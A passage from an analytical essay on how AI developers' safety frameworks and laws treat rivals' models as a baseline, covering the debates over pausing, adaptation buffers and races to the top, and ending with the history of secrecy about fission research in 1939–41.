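The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, also had no clause about rivals. In February 2025 the company wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations across the field adopted similar ones. This was a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise of restraint that holds only if rivals behave in a certain way. It was broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's clause because Google DeepMind could decline to follow its own rules if enough of the industry failed to adopt similar ones, even if no rival had built or released anything dangerous.

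Google DeepMind removed that line in September 2025. The new version still refers to "certain mitigations whose social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". But its specific permission is for adjusting security levels, the protections against theft of a model's weights. The company may adjust these if its model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if it concludes that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

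Relaxing security against weight theft when a comparable model is publicly available is easier to justify than relaxing a filter. Stealing weights is difficult and expensive, and few thieves would bother if they could download something just as good. The case is weaker if "publicly available" includes models that people can use only through a company's website. A thief would still have to steal the weights from some company, and a second poorly defended company would be another target.

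### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon: the rival inside the threshold

Meta's framework, published in February 2025, sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. Under the definition in an appendix, the model has to be "an essential controlling factor", and it reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

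The model in the table above raises a group's chance of success from 3% to 13% when measured against the models of 2023, well past the 5-point threshold. Under Meta's test, the company has to ask whether the attack would happen without this particular model. Arguably it would, because the group could use the rival's model instead and succeed 12% of the time. If so, the model is below Meta's critical threshold even though it is dangerous by the 2023 standard.

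Whether a model counts as critical under Meta's definition also depends on the order of release. A model would count as critical if it alone could make the attack possible. Once a second developer had released an equally capable model, neither would be essential, and two companies using the definition could each cite the other's model as the reason its own wasn't critical. Read literally, the definition would even let Meta cite its own previous model. Meta presumably doesn't intend that, but Williams and colleagues find it unclear how the company applies the test in practice.

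When a model falls below the critical threshold, Meta weighs both its benefits and its risks in deciding how to release it. This has much the same effect as a marginal-risk clause, except that Meta never has to announce an exception, because under its own definition the release is ordinary.

Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, is milder. When Microsoft decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level, it considers the model's "marginal capability uplift" over tools and information that people already have, "including currently available open-weights models". This baseline shifts as new models come out, so a strong new open-weight model could lead Microsoft to put its own model at a lower level, with lighter safeguards. But Microsoft also considers other things, including the effect of mitigations and of social and institutional factors, so a rival's release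 wouldn't automatically lower the level.

In the same month, Amazon wrote thresholds for CBRN weapons and for cyberattacks. Both depend on whether a model gives material "uplift" beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Amazon's only example is a search engine, which suggests a baseline without AI, and in that case competitors' models are irrelevant. But a rival's chatbot is also an existing tool, and Amazon set no cutoff date for which tools count as existing. If rivals' chatbots count, a sufficiently capable one could keep Amazon's model from ever reaching the threshold.

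Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained in their frameworks why they compared themselves with rivals in this way. None of the six mentioned commercial pressure, although Williams and colleagues think companies may also worry that stricter safeguards would put them at a disadvantage.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

Williams and colleagues describe no case of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these passages by October 2025. It might be hard to tell if one had, although OpenAI promised to announce such a change and Anthropic promised at least to acknowledge the overall risk. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would have no separate clause to invoke, because they compare their models with rivals' models as part of ordinary testing.

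OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 gives some evidence about how it behaves when safeguards become burdensome. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company required its strictest security for work on Astra and left many training and evaluation jobs paused until they met the new standard. The company estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It did not suggest that rivals' weaker precautions might justify doing less.

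OpenAI can use its clause about rivals' models only when another developer has already reached the same level of capability without comparable safeguards. The leading company will often have no such rival, so a developer slightly behind it has far more opportunity to use a clause like this.

The April 2025 text has also lasted longer than one might expect in a fast-moving field. When OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, but did not mention the clause on rivals. When OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

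### What the law allows

Lawmakers must also choose a baseline for judging a model's risk, and so far they have made less allowance for rivals' models than the companies have. In the European Union, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code treats protecting a model's weights separately from protecting against harmful use and behaviour.

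The Code exempts a model from its commitment to secure the weights if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is narrower than Google DeepMind's clause because it doesn't cover a model that only equals the best open-weight one, and a closed model with poor security doesn't count as a comparison. The leading American developers are usually months ahead of the best open-weight models, so the exemption will mostly apply to their older or smaller products.

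For safety measures such as filters and monitoring, Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether a company may cite a competitor's weaker model. The Code does give developers lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but only if there are no reasonable grounds for thinking the reference model's risks unacceptable. This is nearly the reverse of a marginal-risk clause, because the developer benefits from resembling a safe model rather than from pointing to a dangerous one.

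California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information a model gives its users if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

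The last condition largely rules out an argument that Meta's test leaves open. A developer can say that its model only repeated what is in a textbook, but not that it only repeated what a rival's chatbot would have told anyone who asked. California's baseline on this point is a world without AI. The exclusion covers only information, so it would not obviously extend to a model that finds the fault in a failed experiment or carries out a cyberattack.

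The law's wording on causes also differs from Meta's. The test is whether a model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, which includes one that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model can contribute materially to an attack even if the attacker could have succeeded with a different one. So two equally dangerous models from different companies could both fall under the law, even though each might escape Meta's critical threshold because the other exists.

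California lets companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks, so a company could presumably include a clause about rivals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet the Californian and European rules, has no such marginal-risk clause and keeps the 2021 baseline for biology.

If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to meet the commitments in this second document, including one not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and it draws on market analyses and lessons from other deployed models when it assesses risk. A rival's release could therefore affect its decision even without a clause about rivals.

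## The case that one developer's restraint makes the world less safe

Some people in the industry argue that everyone would be less safe if a careful developer stopped. This goes further than the argument that restraint changes little, under which restraint is at worst a waste of money. Anthropic made the stronger argument at the start of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It wrote that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit".

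In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of what Kaplan told TIME that month. Kaplan expected that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would "lose relevance as an innovator who understands the frontier of the technology". He was describing a case in which Anthropic's models added no risk beyond what rivals already posed. If they do add risk, Anthropic has to weigh that risk against the lost relevance.

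The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Some people outside the companies agree. Mowshowitz quotes the safety researcher known as davidad, who thinks an international agreement is no longer plausible and that racing now gives most people alive today the best chance of a good outcome.

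### How a pause could raise total risk

A pause does harm in this way only if the developer that pauses had been making other companies' models safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has this effect. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can publish safety methods for others to adopt, put pressure on rivals to match its practices, and tell the public about the risks. Revenue pays for this work, and the research is more useful if the company can study the most capable models.

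Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the careful developer's model would cause 100 units of expected harm, and that rivals' models will cause 1,000. If a rival is likely to catch up in four months and most misuse then moves to the rival's model, holding the model back prevents about 40 units of harm, as in the earlier table. But if holding it back also increases the harm from rivals' models by more than 4%, total harm rises. Under the table's most pessimistic assumptions, holding the model back prevents only 17 units, so total harm rises if rivals' models become more than 1.7% more harmful.

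These percentages are small because the rivals' models together pose ten times the danger of the developer's own. For the same reason, a pause could also do more good than expected: if rivals responded by becoming 4% more careful, its benefit would double. Nobody has measured either effect, so people who agree on everything else can disagree about whether a pause helps or hurts.

The length of the pause matters too, because a company that delays a release by six weeks can go on studying the unreleased model and selling the old one. Anthropic's leaders were worried about a much longer pause. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the old policy's higher levels to require protection against state-backed hackers, and that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to have it ready by then without a pause, potentially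 lasting years, or limits on deployment that would slow the company just as much. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

A pause might still do some good if it alarmed governments into acting. But Karnofsky thinks most people would see it as "crying wolf", because a company can be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous. He gives the example of Claude Opus 4. More than nine months after restricting it as a precaution, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In general, the earlier a developer acts, the less evidence it has to persuade anyone else. Karnofsky does allow that one company pausing alone might one day be the best way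 to sound the alarm.

### When the rival is China

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This worry would remain even if Chinese developers safeguarded their models perfectly, because the danger is that a repressive government would have the most powerful technology.

Competition with China is a much better argument against a national pause than against a pause by one company. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would presumably still be ahead of their Chinese competitors. Even if every American developer stopped for six weeks, they would lose at most about a quarter of the six-to-twelve-month lead that Amodei thinks they have.

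Some delays might even help preserve the lead. A Chinese group that stole an American model's weights would immediately catch up with that model, so time spent protecting the weights could be worth more than the same time spent on training. Amodei also accepts some limits despite competition with China. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

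### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in version 3.0.

Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop a new biological weapon, for example, it plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detection and response. It recommends that the industry do more, including adopting security roughly at RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop hackers working for governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations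 on its own.

GovAI points out that the new policy reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker protections and promises to strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same protections if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. But it will usually be unsure, and then the new policy leaves it with weaker protections than the old one did. The change did not lower any protection already in place.

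In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it thinks AI poses a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how much the comparison mattered, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

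### Appendix A and how anyone could check it

Anthropic set out the commitments that depend on what its competitors do in an appendix with three scenarios. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
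| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

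The meaning of "highly capable" has changed since February. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that AI doing the research is plausibly a large part of the cause and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. If normal progress multiplied the effective resources behind a model by nine each year, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one and multiply them by 81.

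On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. Anthropic didn't name the future models in the filing or say when it expected them, so it is unclear whether the company thinks it will "imminently" have a highly capable model, as the first scenario requires.

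Even this part is hard to check from outside. METR examined Anthropic's progress with access to extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures, just short of a doubling, and that most of the researchers involved leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster.

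To be sure it was in the lead, Anthropic would need comparable information about its rivals, who have the same reason to withhold it. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The promise also lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If it led by four months and needed a year to make its model safe, it could resume after four months with most of the safety work unfinished.

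Anthropic's promise for the scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures applies only if there is evidence that every relevant competitor has them, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong measures, the chance that all four did would be 0.8^4, or about 41%. If every developer adopted this rule, they could all follow it by being careful, but they could also all follow it while none of them was careful, because each could cite the others. Outside reviews of each company's safety measures would help if the reviewers had access and could publish enough for rivals to rely on their conclusions.

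General upleveling is the easiest of the three to check, because a single published safeguard can serve as evidence. If OpenAI described a better filter, outsiders could ask why Anthropic hadn't matched it. They would find it harder to check a claim that the filter would cost Anthropic more. General upleveling is also the only one that would clearly apply in the situation Anthropic fears most, where it has several close rivals and at least one has weak safeguards.

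Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy, on 2 April, that Appendix A does not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances. It said it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but did not promise to. Later versions let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and revised some thresholds. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

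### What the dropped promise was worth

Many critics, several of whom Mowshowitz quotes, took the change as proof that the original promise had been worth little. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that the purpose of a commitment is to be reliable when conditions are unfavourable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic can now cross a threshold before any rival does, which the old exception didn't allow. He thinks the company should describe its new promises as intentions.

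Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, and that METR had suggested an exception for careless competitors when it introduced the idea in 2023. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, thinks the company and its staff, himself included, showed "pretty poor judgement" in how they talked about the early policy.

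Few of these critics want the promise back. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company to account. GovAI also ends more favourable than it began. It thinks Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. GovAI prefers the last, because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

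The promise did have some effect. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its filters against biological weapons so hard to get around without something very much like the old policy. So the promise seems to have worked while it was moderately burdensome to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before it could require a long pause. That is a good reason to be sceptical of the two promises in Appendix A that could require long delays, but less of a reason to doubt the promise to copy rivals' better safeguards, which should be much easier to keep.

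### The feared situation had "not yet arisen"

Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it described, in which careless rivals race past a developer that has paused, had "not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in July. It gave up the promise because it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for. Nobody had yet seen a leading AI developer lose its influence by stopping for a long time.

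Changing the policy early had some merit. Mowshowitz, despite his criticism, thinks it was more honest to abandon the promise in advance than on the day it became inconvenient. Karnofsky makes a stronger argument, that the old policy was already distorting the company's judgement. A pause could follow if a model passed one of the higher thresholds, so staff had a reason not to conclude that one had, whether or not any rival was careless.

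Events later in 2026 give the forecast mixed support. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra to strengthen security, so at least one close rival was willing to give up some speed for caution. In November, Anthropic announced its six-week delay without waiting for others to do the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% at the market open after the announcement, and that Anthropic might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

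The episode suggests that a leading developer can delay for a while without an immediate commercial penalty. However, one morning's share price is weak evidence about customers, and six weeks is far shorter than the pause Anthropic had warned about. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. This delay probably isn't long or costly enough to count.

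### Every developer can think itself the careful one

If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at most one is right, but all five have the same reason to keep going. Mowshowitz expects "you should see one of the other guys" to become an excuse for almost any risk. Garrison Lovely, a journalist he quotes, argues that a company can never decide to stop once it has decided that its taking part makes the race better.

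One developer might still be safer than the rest, in which case the argument could be sound for that company even though its rivals misuse it. The company needs to show that it is the exception, and its own opinion is poor evidence because its staff and investors gain from the conclusion. Outsiders disagree about Anthropic. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei points to times when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

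Being safer than rivals may also not be enough. Mowshowitz writes that "reality does not grade on a curve," and a model can be too dangerous to release even if every competitor's model is worse. Karnofsky might agree, since he doesn't believe any voluntary policies can keep the risk low. He thinks a company should seek the largest reduction in risk for a given cost to its business.

### Whether staying at the frontier speeds up the race

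A careful developer that stays in the race adds to the competition, because its new models give rivals something to match and its success draws in money and talent. Amodei acknowledges that leading gives Anthropic more power to raise standards but "also accelerates the field". By early November, an independent analysis had found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and Nolan reports that some of them blame it for pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

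In the invented example above, continuing was better than pausing if a pause would make rivals' models more than 4% more harmful. Suppose a pause would make them 6% more harmful because Anthropic's research and influence would be lost. If Anthropic's continued presence also made rivals' models 3% more harmful by pushing rivals to move faster, the net advantage of continuing would be only 3%, or 30 units, and pausing would be better because it averts 40. Anthropic therefore has to show that its good influence on rivals outweighs the combined harm from the pressure it puts on them and the risk from its own models.

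Amodei responds by proposing to slow down somewhat while staying near the front. In November he said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. He also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. The shorter wait should limit how much ground it loses to competitors, but it also limits how much the company slows down.

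Amodei also notes that a company can raise its rivals' standards to some extent without being in the lead. A careful developer could therefore choose to stay a few months behind. It would probably keep most of its customers and much of its ability to do useful safety research, while putting less pressure on other developers to hurry. The arguments against a pause lasting years are much weaker when applied to a lag of a few months.

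## The case that acting first buys time and sets precedents

A developer that expects a rival to release a similar model in four months may still have good reasons to hold its own back. Defenders can use those months to prepare. Rivals might copy the developer's safeguards, and lawmakers might later require them. When the developer announces the restriction, governments also learn that a dangerous ability is close.

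### Why the leader usually finds the danger first

The companies that spend the most on computing power tend to reach new AI abilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model in which spending determines how well an AI system performs. As chips and algorithms improve, each dollar buys more performance. More groups can then afford a given level of performance, which they call the "access effect", and each group gets a better system for the same money, which they call the "performance effect". The biggest spenders also benefit from these improvements, so they stay ahead while their older abilities spread.

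The cost of training an AI model can fall quickly. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If a dangerous model costs $100 million to train and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, a group with $10 million could match it after about two years, and a group with $1 million after about four. A rival that already has $100 million doesn't need to wait. Falling costs therefore explain why small groups lag behind much better than they explain the gaps between leading companies.

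There are exceptions. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3, so a modest laboratory could reach some dangerous abilities in biology first. Pilz and colleagues also warn that a developer may not notice what its model can do until the public is using it. If anyone publishes or steals the model's weights, others gain the ability at once.

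### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It refers to the limited time between when a leading model shows what attackers will soon be able to do and when they can do it.

Toner was arguing against people who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. A model can help with a particular attack without being the best available, and the level of ability needed keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects controls on AI to become more intrusive and less effective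 in the same way.

Toner wants society to use the extra time to make attacks less damaging. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could help the operators of power grids and other essential services rework their security, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. To defend against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor disease more closely, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. Most of these measures don't need AI. Toner says she isn't an expert in either field and offers them as a sketch.

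Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make a similar case for reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread. They argue that controlling its spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks good uses. But controlling spread and reducing harm work together, because a delay gives defenders longer to adapt. Toner herself supports limited efforts to delay an ability from becoming widely available.

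If defenders are making progress, a delay is worth more than the earlier formula suggests. That formula treated every month of misuse as equally harmful. Suppose instead that defenders start work when the leader announces its model, that they need D months to finish, and that the danger falls steadily to zero over that time. A rival will certainly release an unguarded equivalent after L months, and all misusers will then switch to it. By holding back until then, the leader averts this share of the harm:

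1 − (1 − L/D)²

With a four-month lag and defences that take two years, the delay prevents 31% of the harm, compared with 17% if the harm were constant over those two years. The share is larger because the delay covers the first months, when defences are weakest and misuse would do the most harm. If the defences take only eight months, the share rises to 75%.

Developers can also use a delay for research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that calls for a pause made little sense to him in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models were then so limited that he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. But he is describing a coordinated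 slowdown. A company that waits alone gets more time to study its own model, but it may barely delay the arrival of the world's most capable model.

### How a race to the top would work

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for competition in which one developer's stronger safeguards lead others to match them. The idea is that once one company shows a precaution is practical, competition for staff, customers and good publicity makes other companies want it too. He doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

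Precautions spread most simply through published research, because a rival can adopt a safety technique without paying to invent it. They can also spread through recruitment, which Amodei describes in most detail. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence.

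This is one chief executive's recollection, and he calls the practice only "X", so outsiders can't check whether a rival changed its behaviour. The explanation is plausible, though, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety.

The argument that acting first sets a precedent is more plausible for some precautions than for others. A rival can copy a published filter cheaply. Customers might reward a company for protecting their data, but they have little reason to reward one for blocking their legitimate questions or withholding its best model. A developer that withholds a model therefore has to rely mostly on its reputation with recruits and journalists to make rivals follow, and withholding a model is one of the most expensive precautions to copy.

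Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for a leader, and that a leader also speeds up the field. A follower can't be the first to restrict an ability that its rivals already sell. A leader that waits too long also loses this chance, so in the first few months it has more influence over how the industry treats a new ability than it will later.

### From one company's practice to a rule

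A company that takes a precaution makes it harder for others to call that precaution impossible. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access similar to an employee's, and urged governments to require the same of other leading developers. He noted that banking regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. By November, he could report that evaluators had started work and that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry. He doesn't show that the accord was based on Anthropic's example, and officials could have drawn on the banking example anyway.

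Safety frameworks similarly began as one company's practice and became a legal requirement in California two years later. Lawmakers had existing documents to work from and could see that companies were able to produce them. A company that already follows a practice also has less reason to oppose a law requiring it, and may want the law so that its competitors face the same compliance costs.

A company that keeps a promise at some expense gives better evidence that others could do the same than one whose promise has never cost it anything. OpenAI's 20% estimate for the computing cost of monitoring, for example, gave regulators a figure to work with. A company that has held a model back will also find it harder to say later that it can't, because staff, customers and journalists can ask why the next model deserves less care, much as critics quoted Anthropic's old promises back to it in February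 2026.

### Warning governments and rivals

Governments can't prepare for an ability they don't know is coming, and the developer usually knows first. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to set up formal ways for leading developers to share what they find. Toner says better forecasts can also lengthen the adaptation buffer, because defenders can start sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Her evidence included OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

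A precautionary designation can give more warning than a confirmed one because the developer doesn't wait for proof. OpenAI announced its precautionary designation for Astra nearly four weeks before release and confirmed it only two days before. Anthropic announced its designation for Claude Opus 4 on the day of release, so it gave no advance notice, but the announcement could still alert people to what later models might do.

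Governments may pay more attention to a demonstrated ability than to a suspected one. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave only to selected organisations, had proved AI to be a tool of "national strategic consequence". He also found many policymakers more open to acting, and other companies moving towards positions that Anthropic had held for years. But Mythos Preview had already found security flaws. Karnofsky's worry about crying wolf applies to a company that says only that it can't rule out a dangerous ability.

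Competitors read these announcements too. A rival that learns an ability is within reach may work harder to get it, so the same warning can shorten the time defenders have.

### The attempts to keep fission secret

A company that makes a precautionary designation reasons as the physicist Leo Szilard did in 1939. Physicists had learned that January that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release energy. If each split also released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists in the democracies to stop publishing on the question before anyone knew the answer. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought the danger was remote. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing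 the possibility down, while to Szilard it meant "to assume that it would happen and take all the necessary precautions".

*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, uses the physicists' letters and telegrams to reconstruct what happened next. Under the plan it describes, physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately. The Columbia group delayed its papers, and leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington agreed to cooperate.

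Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which had already reported in March that fission releases neutrons, turned down the plan in early April. On 22 April it published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, enough to convince many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The Columbia group saw no point in waiting and published too.

The French published because they believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact to delay publication. Weart found that the only other group doing a comparable experiment was at Columbia, and it was offering to wait. A news story had added to the confusion by wrongly suggesting that the Washington laboratory had already announced the French result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes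 (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, instead attributes their decision to a letter that one American group had sent to a journal before everyone had joined the plan. On Weart's account, Joliot-Curie's group made the same mistake as a developer that releases a model because it wrongly assumes many others are about to.

The April paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks nobody could have contained the news after that, and dates a secret German meeting on fission to a week later. Weart's belief that the plan had come "within an inch of success" seems too generous. Ord notes that once they knew of fission, three physicists, including Fermi and Joliot-Curie, each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities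 of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, report that the German army's research chief had his staff collecting papers on fission soon after the French report in March. Silence in April might have hidden a useful measurement for a while, but German officials were already interested.

### Whether the graphite secret misled Germany

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he withheld his own calculations on nuclear reactors and persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back a paper that pointed the way to a plutonium bomb. The most famous secret concerned graphite. A reactor using natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the result, but kept it secret after a senior colleague asked him to.

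In January 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. Weart therefore thinks that if Fermi had published, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject most of this story. Bothe used the purest graphite that Germany made in quantity, but it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any of the graphites in Fermi's experiments. The paper recalculates the wartime results with modern data and puts the German graphite's absorption at 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 to 5.5 for the American graphites. Pure carbon would have had about 3.2.

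Another German physicist found the boron within months. The army knew about the boron when it rejected graphite in February 1942, but considered purer graphite practically impossible to make. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. The Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

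German physicists would also have learned little from Fermi's secret number, because Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value for carbon, 3.0 millibarns, in a report for the German army. Fermi's measurement was close to the right answer almost certainly because of a lucky error. Publishing it might have made the Germans suspect their graphite sooner, but they would still have lacked better coke to make it from.

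Historians also disagree about how hard the Germans were trying. Popp and de Klerk argue that the scientists avoided progress so that politicians would not become interested in a bomb, while Park and colleagues attribute the choice of heavy water to shortages and wartime priorities. The project was certainly small. Popp and de Klerk put its cost at about $2 million, roughly a thousandth of what the Americans spent building the bomb in the Manhattan Project.

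MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard and concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", but may not have made much difference. The physicists could not have known in 1940 that the German project would stay so small, so secrecy was a reasonable precaution even if it achieved little.

### The precedent that outlasted the failure

The case is better evidence that acting first sets a precedent than that it buys time. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard, began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government help. Breit planned to print the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so authors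 would lose less credit by waiting.

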